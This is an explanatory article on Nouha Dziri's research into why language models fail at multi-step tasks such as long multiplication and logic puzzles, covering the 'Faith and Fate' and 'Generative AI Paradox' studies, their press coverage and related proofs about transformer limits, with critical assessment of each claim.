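# Nouha Dziri and press coverage of the limits of chatbots

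## The 2023 experiments on multiplication and logic puzzles

Nouha Dziri is a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Her website, *Nouha Dziri*, describes her co-leading safety and post-training work for OLMo, Ai2's open language model. The Singapore Conference on AI listed her as safety lead in *Nouha DZIRI* (2025). Her work on reasoning drew reporters because chatbots that wrote fluent prose and working code failed at arithmetic that children learn in school. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025), she said the models' "amazing capabilities" in other areas had made researchers curious about whether they really reason.

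In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested that contrast under controlled conditions. They posted the study in May and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Predicting words and composing steps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM by having a program predict the next token, a word or word fragment, in very large amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. To answer a question, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Most LLMs use a neural network design called the transformer, a stack of layers in which each position in the text can draw information from the positions before it.

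Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into such a model. If it multiplies correctly, it has either stored the answer or picked up some method from its training text. Multiplication helps to tell these apart because it is a compositional task, meaning that one has to build the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Dziri and colleagues illustrate this with 7 × 49. The school method, drawn as a computation graph, looks like this:

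```
7, 9 --> 63 --> 3 -----------------------> 343
          |                                 ^
          +---> carry 6 ---> 34 ------------+
                              ^
7, 4 --> 28 ------------------+
```

Each number is a value in the calculation, and each arrow runs from a value to a step that uses it. To multiply 7 by 49, one first multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

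The graph also gives two measures of difficulty, depth and average parallelism. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps, which here is four (from 9 to 63, to the carried 6, to 34, to 343). Average parallelism is the number of values divided by the depth. The example has nine values, counting the 7 once, so its average parallelism is 2.25. This is roughly how many intermediate results a solver has to keep track of at once. Longer numbers produce deeper and wider graphs.

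### Three tasks and the scores of early 2023

The multiplication problems went up to five digits by five. For a second task, Dziri and colleagues generated zebra puzzles, also known as Einstein's riddle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house and with which attributes. In one sample puzzle with three houses in a row, Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan and the soccer fan are neighbors. The basketball fan must therefore live at one end of the row, and since Arnold lives in the third house, Eric lives in the first. The solver makes a series of such deductions to fill in a table of houses and attributes, and a larger table makes the puzzle harder.

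The remaining task comes from dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it. Given a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5, the solver has to choose the numbers with the highest sum without taking two neighbors. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. The standard procedure starts at the right-hand end and records, for each position, the best sum available from there on. It either skips the number and keeps the sum from the next position, or takes the number and adds the sum from two positions along, whichever gives the higher total. For this list, the recorded sums from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

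Between January and May 2023, the team ran these problems on OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-3, and on Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's LLaMA, using 500 test examples per task. On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59%. The table adds GPT-4 scores from Dziri's (2023) Ai2 blog summary, *Faith and fate*, and puzzle scores that Quanta Magazine later published.

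| Problem | GPT-4's accuracy, early 2023 |
|---|---|
| Multiplication, 3 digits by 3 | 59% |
| The same, with worked steps in the prompt | 92% |
| Multiplication, 4 digits by 4 | 4% |
| Zebra puzzle, 2 houses with 2 attributes | 100% |
| Zebra puzzle, 4 houses with 4 attributes | 10% |
| Zebra puzzle, 5 houses with 5 attributes | 0% |

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt without showing the working barely helped with multiplication and did not help with the puzzles. Examples that spelled out every step, which the researchers call scratchpads, helped much more, as the 92% shows. Even with these, accuracy on the largest problems stayed near zero. This is harder to explain away than the bare scores, because a person who knows the method and has pencil and paper will make some slips on long multiplications but still get a fair number right.

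### More practice for GPT-3

To check whether the models had simply been trained on too few multiplications, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, training the existing model further on one task at a time. They used about 1.8 million multiplication problems (up to three digits by three and four digits by two), about 142,000 of the list problems, and about 41,000 puzzles of up to four houses with four attributes. For multiplication and the list task, they set aside a tenth of the problems for validation and another tenth for testing, so that a high score could not come from memorizing the exact questions.

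GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practiced, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. According to Quanta Magazine, it correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit number 2% of the time. Such problems are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in kind or size from those in training. The difference here is slight, because multiplying four digits by three takes the same operations as three by three, only more of them.

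The researchers then repeated the training with the steps written out in the training text, this time stopping at three digits by two. Alexis Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, describes accuracy between 0.92 and 1 for every size inside the training range and far lower accuracy everywhere outside it. The puzzles followed the same pattern, as did the list task when the team trained on lists of up to five numbers and tested on lists of six to ten. GPT-3 had learned to reproduce the steps for familiar sizes without learning a procedure that worked for the next size up.

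The team also tested whether longer training or a different tokenization would help. Neural networks sometimes begin to generalize long after they have fit their training data (known as grokking), so the team kept training on multiplication well past that point, for 60 passes through the data without steps and 40 with them. These runs cost $50,000 and $40,000 respectively, and performance on larger problems did not improve. This does not rule out improvement with a much larger budget, as the team in effect accepted by calling the approach inefficient even if it works. To test tokenization, the way a model splits numbers into fragments, the team trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch on 90 million examples of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It failed on three-by-three problems even though they were within its training range, which suggests that ordinary training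 on questions and answers has trouble with multiplication even without extrapolation to longer numbers.

Training GPT-3 on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five digits was too expensive. Dziri and colleagues counted about 9.1 billion examples. At OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, they estimated that four passes through the data would cost $12 million with only questions and answers and $700 million with written steps. The second figure looks too high, since their stated 250 tokens per example would bring the cost to about $180 million. Adding a digit to each factor multiplies the number of problems by a hundred, so training on every problem cannot replace learning a general method.

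### Matching pieces of old calculations

Dziri and colleagues propose that models such as GPT-3 learned what they call linearized subgraph matching rather than the method itself. A subgraph is a piece of a calculation, such as 7 × 9 = 63 with its carried 6 inside 7 × 49. "Linearized" means that the model sees these pieces as lines of text. In their account, the model answers a new problem by matching parts of it to pieces it saw in training and stringing the results together. Gallagher compares this to a search engine that stitches together approximate recollections. Matching works well when a problem needs only a few common pieces, and badly when it needs many pieces or unfamiliar ones.

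Part of the evidence comes from answers that were wrong as a whole but right in places. To predict which places, the researchers calculated how much each input digit reveals about each output digit. Their measure is

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the input digits X. It runs from 0, when the inputs reveal nothing, to 1, when they settle the matter. For two four-digit numbers, the two last digits fix the last digit of the product completely (1.0), and the two first digits go most of the way toward fixing the first (0.793). The same pair of last digits reveals little about the second-to-last digit of the product (0.101). The models' partial successes fit these predictions, with the ends of the product coming out right far more often than the whole. A model that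 followed the school method but slipped now and then would often get the ends right too, so this pattern cannot decide between the two accounts.

The team also tested more directly whether success depended on familiarity. For each intermediate value in a test problem, they counted how often the full chain of calculations behind it appeared in the training data. In both multiplication and the list task, the chains behind correct answers appeared much more often than those behind wrong ones. This is a correlation, and the authors wrote only that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct outputs.

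The most striking finding was that correct answers often followed incorrect working. The team compared each written step with the true calculation and sorted the mistakes into three types. A local error is a wrong operation on correct inputs. A propagation error is a correct operation on inputs that were already wrong. A restoration error is a correct value that the written operation does not actually produce. Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list task. They were rare in multiplication, but 82.3% of the correct final answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, followed working that contained at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's original training text contained many complete products and far fewer intermediate steps. They could not confirm this because OpenAI gave no access to the model's internal activity, which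 they list as a limitation of the study. The result is good evidence that the written steps did not faithfully record how the model reached its answers, but weaker evidence of how it did reach them.

Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The authors infer that the models had memorized single steps but could not plan and compose them. The counts also fit a simpler explanation, that one early mistake makes the results that depend on it wrong even if every later step is sound. A model that composes its steps well would then show few local errors and many propagated ones.

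### How small errors compound

The theoretical part of the paper works out this second possibility. Suppose that a task consists of applying the same step n times, each time to the previous result. Let ε be the probability that the model gets a step wrong when its input is right, and let c be the highest probability that it lands on the right value when its input is wrong. Write s(n) for the chance of being right after n steps. There are two ways to be right: the previous result was right and the step succeeded, or the previous result was wrong and luck repaired it. This gives

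s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) · s(n−1) + c · (1 − s(n−1)).

As n grows, the bound falls exponentially toward c/(c + ε). If lucky repairs are much rarer than errors, that limit is close to zero, and the model almost always fails on long problems.

With no repairs (c = 0), the chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 20-step problem succeeds about 82% of the time, a 100-step problem about 37%, and a 500-step problem less than 1%. A small, constant error rate is therefore enough to make scores drop steeply from good to near zero, without any sudden loss of ability.

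Dziri and colleagues prove a companion result for width, the number n of separate calculations that a task requires before their results are combined. In long multiplication, for example, one multiplies a number by each digit of another and then adds up the rows. If the adding is perfect, errors in the separate calculations are independent, and wrong results rarely combine into a right total, then the probability of a correct answer again falls exponentially as n grows.

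The argument depends on the assumptions that the error rate stays above some fixed level however much the model improves, and that the model recovers from mistakes only by luck. Changing either assumption changes the numbers greatly. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model completes 500 steps correctly about 61% of the time. If the model keeps its 1% error rate but has a 9% chance at each step of correcting an earlier mistake, its success rate levels off at 90% as problems get longer. *Faith and Fate* defends a small c, the chance of recovering from a mistake, by pointing out that a step with many possible results will seldom produce the correct one by accident. That is reasonable for accidental recovery, but it does not cover a system that rereads and corrects its work, and the paper itself recommends adding "refinement methods" of that sort.

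Dziri and her co-authors also note that the propositions apply to any high-performing estimator of a reasoning task. The proofs don't refer to layers, attention or next-word prediction, and they apply equally to a person who makes errors at a fixed rate and never checks the work. The paper connects them to transformers through a separate claim, based on the experiments, that picking one word after another limits a model's capacity to recover from its errors.

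### Particular models or the design itself?

The experiments tested a few language models from the spring of 2023. The transformer is a design, and GPT-4 is one model built on it, with a particular body of text and training method, so its failure at a task does not show that every transformer must fail. This is the main objection to reading the study as a discovery about the architecture. Dziri and her co-authors give the objection some support, writing that all of their tasks belong to a class of problems that transformers can, in principle, express. They asked whether models are likely to solve such problems in practice.

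Later work shows how much the training method can affect results. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a study in which Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and collaborators examined why models fail at four-digit multiplication. The university reports that a two-layer transformer, which failed completely under standard training, reached 99% accuracy after one addition to its training, without being trained directly on written-out steps. The researchers found that the model stored partial products and retrieved them later. The architecture can evidently hold a working method for multiplication that standard training does not produce. Whether such a model could apply the method to longer numbers is a separate question.

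Gallagher raises a related difficulty. Other researchers had changed how a transformer represents the position of each digit, and their models could then add numbers much longer than any in training, but multiplication did not improve as much. If subgraph matching were a general limit of transformers, it is hard to see why such a specific fix would work for addition. Results also depend on the prompt. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, an August post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Bob (2023) taught GPT-4 the procedure roughly as one would teach a person and got it to multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. He had planned to mention the four-digit failure in the title but left it out when he realized he had shown only that his prompt did not work.

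This objection does not affect several findings in "Faith and Fate." The paper recorded the tested models' scores, the collapse of fine-tuned GPT-3 outside its training range, the link between success and familiar pieces of calculation, and the correct answers that followed faulty working. The compounding argument is sound wherever its assumptions hold. The paper's larger claims, however, depend on generalizing from those models to the transformer architecture. It claims that transformers have "fundamental limits" on compositional problems, that transformers as a class solve such problems by matching, and that writing out the steps cannot fix the weakness because it comes from producing one word at a time.

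On that last point, the paper says its findings "suggest" a fundamental challenge, while Dziri's blog summary six months later says the results "reveal" an inherent one. Elsewhere the paper says only that transformers "could be" limited "out-of-the-box". Dziri and her co-authors acknowledged that their budget and limited access to GPT-4 kept them from pushing the tests further, and they invited groups with more resources to try.

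## The first press reports, 2023 to 2024

Dziri herself wrote the first accounts of "Faith and Fate" for general readers. She posted one on Ai2's blog on November 17, 2023, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that explains AI research to the public, published a second version on December 3. She said the work was timely because of the hype around transformers, which some people had come to believe could handle any task with ease.

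Her main point for non-specialists was that a problem can look as if it takes many steps of reasoning and still be easy for a model that has seen most of the pieces in training. She therefore advised readers to take strong performance "with a certain grain of salt". She did not object to shortcuts themselves, since people use them too, but she said people can tell when a shortcut applies. On the Ai2 blog she called this "a skill LLMs seem to lack". The Montreal version replaces "LLMs" with "machines", which makes the claim much broader on the same evidence.

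Both versions repeat the paper's claim that the weakness comes from picking one word after another. The experiments could not establish this, because the team tested only models that write this way and had nothing to compare them with.

Dziri advised using the models where an approximate answer is enough, such as finding the leading digit of a product. A model that has learned how leading digits combine might estimate 4,812 × 3,097 at about 15 million without doing the multiplication, which is close enough for a rough budget but not for an invoice. For harder tasks, she suggested adding planning modules or refinement methods that improve an answer over several rounds. Refinement works only if something can tell a good answer from a bad one, and another study that Dziri worked on in 2023 cast doubt on whether the models could. Science News covered both studies the following summer.

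### Science News on what test scores show

Ananya asked in a 2024 Science News article, *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, whether high benchmark scores justify the claim that LLMs understand and reason. A benchmark is a large set of questions of one kind that researchers use to give each model an overall score. MMLU, a popular benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

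There were several reasons to doubt benchmark scores. Developers collect training text online, where benchmarks are also available, so a model may have seen the questions before. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data. Researchers who tested 11 models found that just changing the order of the answer options could affect performance.

Questions can also contain clues that their designers overlooked. In one test of common sense, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. The solver must decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. Since people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, a model can pick the more common phrase without understanding what happened. Yanai Elazar, another Ai2 researcher, and his colleagues gave an LLM called RoBERTa nonsensical versions of such sentences.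 It still gave the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give no more than 50%.

Dziri and Elazar drew different lessons from such results. Dziri thought a good enough test could reveal what a model can do, and wanted harder, more adversarial tests because models that score 100% might give "a false illusion about their capabilities". Elazar thought a high score shows only that a model does well on that dataset, and doubted that any single dataset could represent something as broad as common sense. "Faith and Fate" illustrates Dziri's concern. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, so a benchmark limited to those sizes would have made it look as if the model had mastered the skill.

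Ananya also described tests that measure more than a model's overall score. One method is to change a familiar rule. GPT-4 was good at adding numbers such as 27 and 62 in ordinary base 10, but much worse in base 9, where the answer is written 100 instead of 89. Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues tested whether six models judged a sentence the same way after a rewording that kept its meaning. On unfamiliar material, the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions.

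### How the article used the multiplication study

Multiplication suits this kind of testing because researchers can produce new problems of any size and check each step. Ananya reported that accuracy fell on longer numbers, that GPT-3 was fine-tuned, and that correct answers sometimes followed faulty working. Dziri explained the early successes by saying that problems with few digits "can be easily memorized".

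The article is misleading on one important point. Ananya wrote that the fine-tuned GPT-3 was nearly perfect on examples from its training but did poorly on unseen ones. In the experiment, it did poorly only on unseen problems with longer numbers than those in its training, so it had done more than memorize the training examples.

The article is also more definite than the paper about the cause. According to Ananya, Dziri said that correct answers with wrong steps confirm that the model sometimes relies on memorization. In the paper, she and her co-authors wrote only that pattern matching might be the cause. A smaller discrepancy is that Ananya gives the number of training examples as 8.1 billion, while the paper gives 9.1 billion. The lower figure matches the number of problems in which both factors have exactly five digits, which explains the difference.

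Dziri acknowledged a weakness that affects all such research. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it included a given problem. Researchers have to make "lots of assumptions", she said, and choose their tasks very carefully. Her team had assumed, for instance, that a procedure people find easy to follow would also be easy for a model trained on human language. The problem is less serious for the fine-tuning experiments, where the team at least knew which examples it had added. It is more serious for GPT-4's original scores, because nobody outside OpenAI could say how much multiplication the model's training data contained.

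### The Generative AI Paradox

The other study has no arithmetic in it. West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared how well models produce text and images with how well they pass tests of understanding. Dziri was one of five joint first authors, and the team presented the work in Vienna in May 2024. Their hypothesis is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε.

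Here t is a task, g is a score for generating answers, u is a score for understanding, and ε is a sizable margin. This means that a person who writes answers as well as the model would understand such answers much better than the model does. The claim is about the gap between people and models, so it can hold even if a model scores higher on understanding than on generation.

Between July and September 2023, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two versions of the same tasks, drawn from 13 datasets that covered dialogue, reading, summarization, common sense and simple inference. In one version, the model wrote an answer, and paid online workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to pick the correct answer from a list. To get scores for people, workers judged existing human-written answers and also did the multiple-choice version themselves.

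On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking answers. Both models did so on seven. The phrase "consistently fall short" in the paper's abstract is therefore a little strong.

The most dramatic figures come from a summarization task in which GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a document. It was right every time when the wrong options summarized other documents, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong summaries of the same document. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so something was drawing GPT-4 toward the wrong answers, possibly their style. GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries itself, from documents in which the researchers had swapped up to two names or other details, while a person had written the correct one. The study's workers often preferred GPT-4's writing to people's because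 it was longer and more elegant. Workers still stayed accurate on the hard options, so people could detect the mistakes.

In another test, the model wrote a passage, workers confirmed that it was acceptable, and the model then answered multiple-choice questions about it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made errors, and people did better on the same questions. The researchers assumed that people would score almost perfectly on questions about passages they had written themselves, but did not test this.

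For images, the team asked questions about pictures from the generator Midjourney. People answered 96% to 98% correctly, depending on the source of the picture, and Google's Bard chatbot answered 56% to 74% correctly. Because one program drew the pictures and another answered the questions, this does not show that a single system failed to understand its own work. The team states in the published paper that the hypothesis does not require one model to do both.

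Some of the errors are disputable. The earlier preprint, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), includes a GPT-4 story in which three friends spend years saving money and sketching designs before they decide to build a house. Bob, an architect, then sketches one. When the researchers asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once. They marked this wrong, reasoning that Bob had sketched many designs over the years. But the story attributes that sketching to all three friends, and a careful human reader might also answer "once". The researchers picked the example by hand for a small set of failures, separate from the scored tests.

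Dziri told Science News that the overall result was "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate". For people, she said, "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text". The result is less puzzling under the first explanation West and colleagues propose, which is that training directly rewards a model for reproducing expert text and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do so.

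Models can also be better at judging an answer than at producing one. In the preprint's appendix, the researchers asked GPT-4 for text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word and "beach" as the seventh. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met the constraint than at writing text that did. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on simple invented facts and found that they could recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer unprompted. Ananya's summary, that for LLMs generating content does not depend on understanding it, is therefore too general. These results also suggest that Dziri's advice about refinement is most promising for tasks with precise requirements that a model can check.

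In May 2024, Dziri presented both studies in a talk titled *What it can create, it may not understand* for the University of Cambridge. In the abstract, she asked whether the models' errors were incidental or signs of more substantial limitations, and urged caution in interpreting AI by analogy with human intelligence.

### Whether the comparison with people was fair

The same caution applies to the models' failures. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often question a model's successes while taking its failures at face value. A model may fail because of the test conditions, just as a student may be unable to solve a problem mentally but solve it at once with pen and paper. They describe an experiment in which people outperformed language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had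 received instructions, training and feedback, and the models none. The models did as well as people or better when another researcher gave them a few examples.

Millière and Rathkopf make this objection in general terms, but it applies to the paradox study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given no examples. The human workers were the 130 best performers in a paid qualifying round. On each multiple-choice language question, the study compared a single attempt by a model with the majority vote of three of these workers.

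West and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, though their design partly addresses it. The same models also wrote answers without examples and did well, whereas a general handicap should have lowered both scores. This reasoning is weaker if the handicap mainly affects multiple-choice questions, which it might, since scores can change with the order of the options. The researchers list more extensive comparisons with people as future work.

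Later evidence supports the broader worry about judging models by human exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at writing or editing examples, and a little over a quarter of the time at judging whether an example fit, where guessing would fail half the time. People who can give a good definition can nearly always apply it, so a good definition is strong evidence that a person understands the concept. It was much weaker evidence for these models, which is close to what Dziri had warned about perfect scores. Unlike in the paradox study, the models also had trouble generating examples.

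### Dziri's other press appearances in 2024

Dziri (2025) lists four more articles from that year on her website's press page. In February, TechCrunch covered why treating a chatbot nicely might improve its performance. In June, Le Monde asked how serious "hallucinations", or factual errors and inventions in chatbots' answers, are and whether developers can overcome them. In July, Marktechpost covered WildTeaming, an automated way of composing jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. In December, Science reported that AI writing was improving but still could not match human creativity. The first two subjects are relevant to how far people can rely on chatbots, but none of the four headlines refers to multi-step problems or to "Faith and Fate". Dziri's own summaries of 2023 are all about that study. Science News describes it at length alongside the paradox study, without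 giving either title.

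## Quanta's January 2025 article and the proofs it reported

On January 31, 2025, Quanta Magazine published an article about Dziri's experiments and a group of mathematical proofs about transformers. Anil Ananthaswamy wrote it, according to Mind Matters, a news site that reprinted its ending. The article opens with the zebra puzzle that Life International printed in 1962 and goes through the 2023 scores. It then describes proofs that transformers cannot solve certain compositional problems, followed by two methods that let them solve more. It concludes that these methods do not remove the underlying limits.

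### Who said what

Dziri's remarks in the article are cautious, and none goes as far as "Faith and Fate", which had claimed "fundamental limits" for transformers. She said that on hard tasks the models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" in training, or at least that they approximate, "and that approximation can be wrong". She also said that a model that truly understood multiplication "should get the implicit algorithm", and that GPT-3's failure to do so "raises a lot of questions". She was firmest about GPT-3 on the puzzles, saying it was "mimicking something that it has seen". Her last comment was that if researchers work out how the models reason, "we can probably fix them".

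The other scientists were cautious too. Andrew Wilson of New York University, who took no part in the study, said such work helps researchers decide whether transformers are the right architecture for "universal learning". He also thought "basic interventions" might bring a lot of progress without a new architecture. Binghui Peng, who worked on several of the proofs, said that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that the problems can be scaled up too.

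The strongest claims in the article are Quanta's own. The subheading refers to "a hard limit to their abilities". In the text, Ananthaswamy writes that the successes in pushing transformers further "increasingly look like short-term fixes", that some compositional problems "will always be beyond" transformer-based LLMs, and that LLMs are "fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen". He attributes none of these claims to a scientist. They are his interpretation of the experiments and proofs together, so they depend on what the proofs establish.

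### The birthday of Chopin's father

Peng, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, suspected that models make up facts partly because they cannot combine the facts they have. Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771. To give the birthday of Frédéric's father, a model has to find the father and then the father's birthday. This is function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. If g gives a person's father and f gives a person's birthday, the answer is f(g(Frédéric)).

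Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, asked whether a single transformer layer can do this when the prompt lists n values of each function and then poses a question. In such a layer, each position in the text gives every position a weight and takes the weighted average of the information stored there. The layer does this H times in parallel, in units called heads. Each average consists of d numbers, and each number takes up p bits. The theorem is that the layer must get some questions wrong whenever

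H(d + 1)p < n log n,

with the logarithm to base 2. The right-hand side is the number of bits it takes to write out f in full, since each of its n entries is one of n possible values. The left-hand side is the most that the position giving the answer can learn about f.

The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Faye knows all the birthdays, Grace knows all the fathers, and Xavier knows the question. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that the father is Nicolas. Faye does not know that Xavier needs Nicolas's birthday, so her message has to cover everyone's. If it is shorter than n log n bits, there are more possible lists of birthdays than possible messages, so two different lists must produce the same message. Those lists differ on at least one person's birthday, and if the question depends on that birthday, Xavier cannot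 tell which one is right.

A layer that composed functions reliably would let the three of them get around this. A weighted average is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into a part from Faye's facts, a part from Grace's and a part from the question. For each head, Faye would need to send only d numbers for her part of the numerator and one number for her part of the denominator. The total is H(d + 1)p bits, which is too few by assumption.

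The layer has difficulty because it must collect information about birthdays before it has identified the person whose birthday is needed. Peng and his co-authors point out that g hardly matters to the argument. The same proof covers a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer has to appear at the last word, which does not contain Einstein's name. A second layer can look up Nicolas after the first has found him. Modern LLMs have scores of layers, and the authors acknowledge that their result does not hold for more than one.

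The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. For a layer with 100 heads, d = 100 and 16-bit numbers, the left-hand side is 161,600 bits, so the theorem applies only when the prompt covers about 12,000 people or more. Above that size, the guaranteed error rate rises slowly from zero and never exceeds one in three. Peng told Quanta that the layer fails if its "total number of parameters" is smaller than the domain, but this is a loose summary. The attention matrices in this example layer would hold about 300 million parameters, far more than the 161,600 bits that count in the proof.

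### From one layer to many

For models with more layers, Peng and colleagues used a different argument, based on memory. A computer can work out a transformer's next word using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, because it can recalculate intermediate values instead of storing them. L is the class of problems that can be solved with that little memory, and NL is the class that can be solved if the program may also make lucky guesses. Most computer scientists believe that NL is larger than L, but nobody had proved it when Peng and his colleagues wrote. If NL is larger, no transformer that answers at once can solve large cases of certain problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal.

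In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (December 2024), Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit for multilayer models without any such conjecture. They later presented it at FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The task is to compute a chain of L functions, where each step combines the previous result with a further piece of the question. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, starting with the one needed last. An LLM processes each position using only the text up to that point, so it processes the description of the last function without information about what the question will require from it.

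The theorem holds the number of layers fixed at L and lets the prompt length n grow. The model fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

To handle longer prompts, the number of heads, the dimensions or the precision would have to grow as a power of n. The same paper shows that the task becomes easy either with one more layer, even at a very small width, or with a single layer if the model can output L intermediate results.

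The exponent is tiny, just 1/256 with two layers, which matters when applying the theorem in practice. If Hdp is 160,000, about the size of the layer above, the theorem as stated applies to prompts of at least 10^1,332 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The result is still an achievement because it is proved, while earlier work on multilayer models relied on unproved conjectures. There is no comparable proof for plainer chains of facts like the Chopin question. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that proving limits for multilayer models remains difficult unless one restricts how they attend or chooses a more complex task, as Chen and his co-authors did.

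### Two ways to get further

The first method the article describes changes how a model keeps track of digits. A transformer normally labels each token by its place in the whole text, which makes it hard to match digits in the same column. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead labeled each digit by its place within its own number. They wrote the numbers back to front, so that all the ones digits shared a label, all the tens digits shared the next, and so on. During training, the labels started from a random point between 1 and 100, so the model was trained on high labels even though no training number had more than 20 digits.

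Quanta reports that a model trained this way added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for one without the extra labels. The team's models were also nearly perfect at multiplying numbers of up to 15 digits, but only within the range they had trained on, a result the article does not mention. That is far beyond GPT2-XL, which failed to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers in "Faith and Fate" despite training on such problems. McLeish and his co-authors trained small models on narrow tasks such as arithmetic and sorting, and did not test whether the labels would work in a model that also handles ordinary language.

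The second method is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analyzed what these steps add. They posted the paper in May 2023, the same month as "Faith and Fate". Haotian Ye, whom Quanta interviewed, was one of its four equal lead authors.

Their proof compares a transformer to an electronic circuit. A fixed number of layers can carry out many operations side by side but only a few one after another. Feng and his co-authors considered arithmetic expressions with brackets, such as (2 + 3) × (7 − 4), and systems of linear equations. They assumed that shallow circuits (a class known as TC0) cannot do everything that somewhat deeper ones (NC1) can, which is widely believed but unproved. Under that assumption, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot give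 the answers directly for long inputs unless it is impractically large.

A transformer that writes out its steps needs only five layers of fixed width to evaluate expressions of any length. At each step it replaces a part such as (2 + 3) with 5, copies the rest, and continues from the shorter expression. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the number of operations it can do in sequence grows with the length of the written solution. The researchers proved this by constructing such a transformer, and proved a similar result for a broad class of dynamic programming problems. The list task in "Faith and Fate" has the form that result requires, since each recorded sum depends on one number from the list and two earlier sums.

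They also trained small models on a million examples per task. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect, while deeper models that answered directly usually failed. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on those with 16 to 18. The extension is modest, but GPT-3's performance collapsed just outside its training range. Ye warned in Quanta that the proof shows what a model could do in theory, and that real models may not achieve it.

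A model can work through a long chain of functions by writing out the steps, but Peng and his co-authors also proved that a single layer needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). In their proof, the number of functions in the chain grows at the same rate, so the minimum is a roughly constant number of steps per function. In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) showed that an idealized single layer needs exactly ℓ steps to compose ℓ functions.

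### Whether the proofs explain the 2023 failures

Peng and his co-authors believe that their memory argument "goes a long way towards explaining" the results of Dziri's team. This is doubtful, partly because the argument holds only for problems above some unknown size, and GPT-4 failed at multiplying four-digit numbers. The same doubt applies to the failures they collected themselves. In one, GPT-4 received three statements about the relative positions of four places and got a direction wrong. They call this evidence anecdotal and describe complexity results as "mere warnings".

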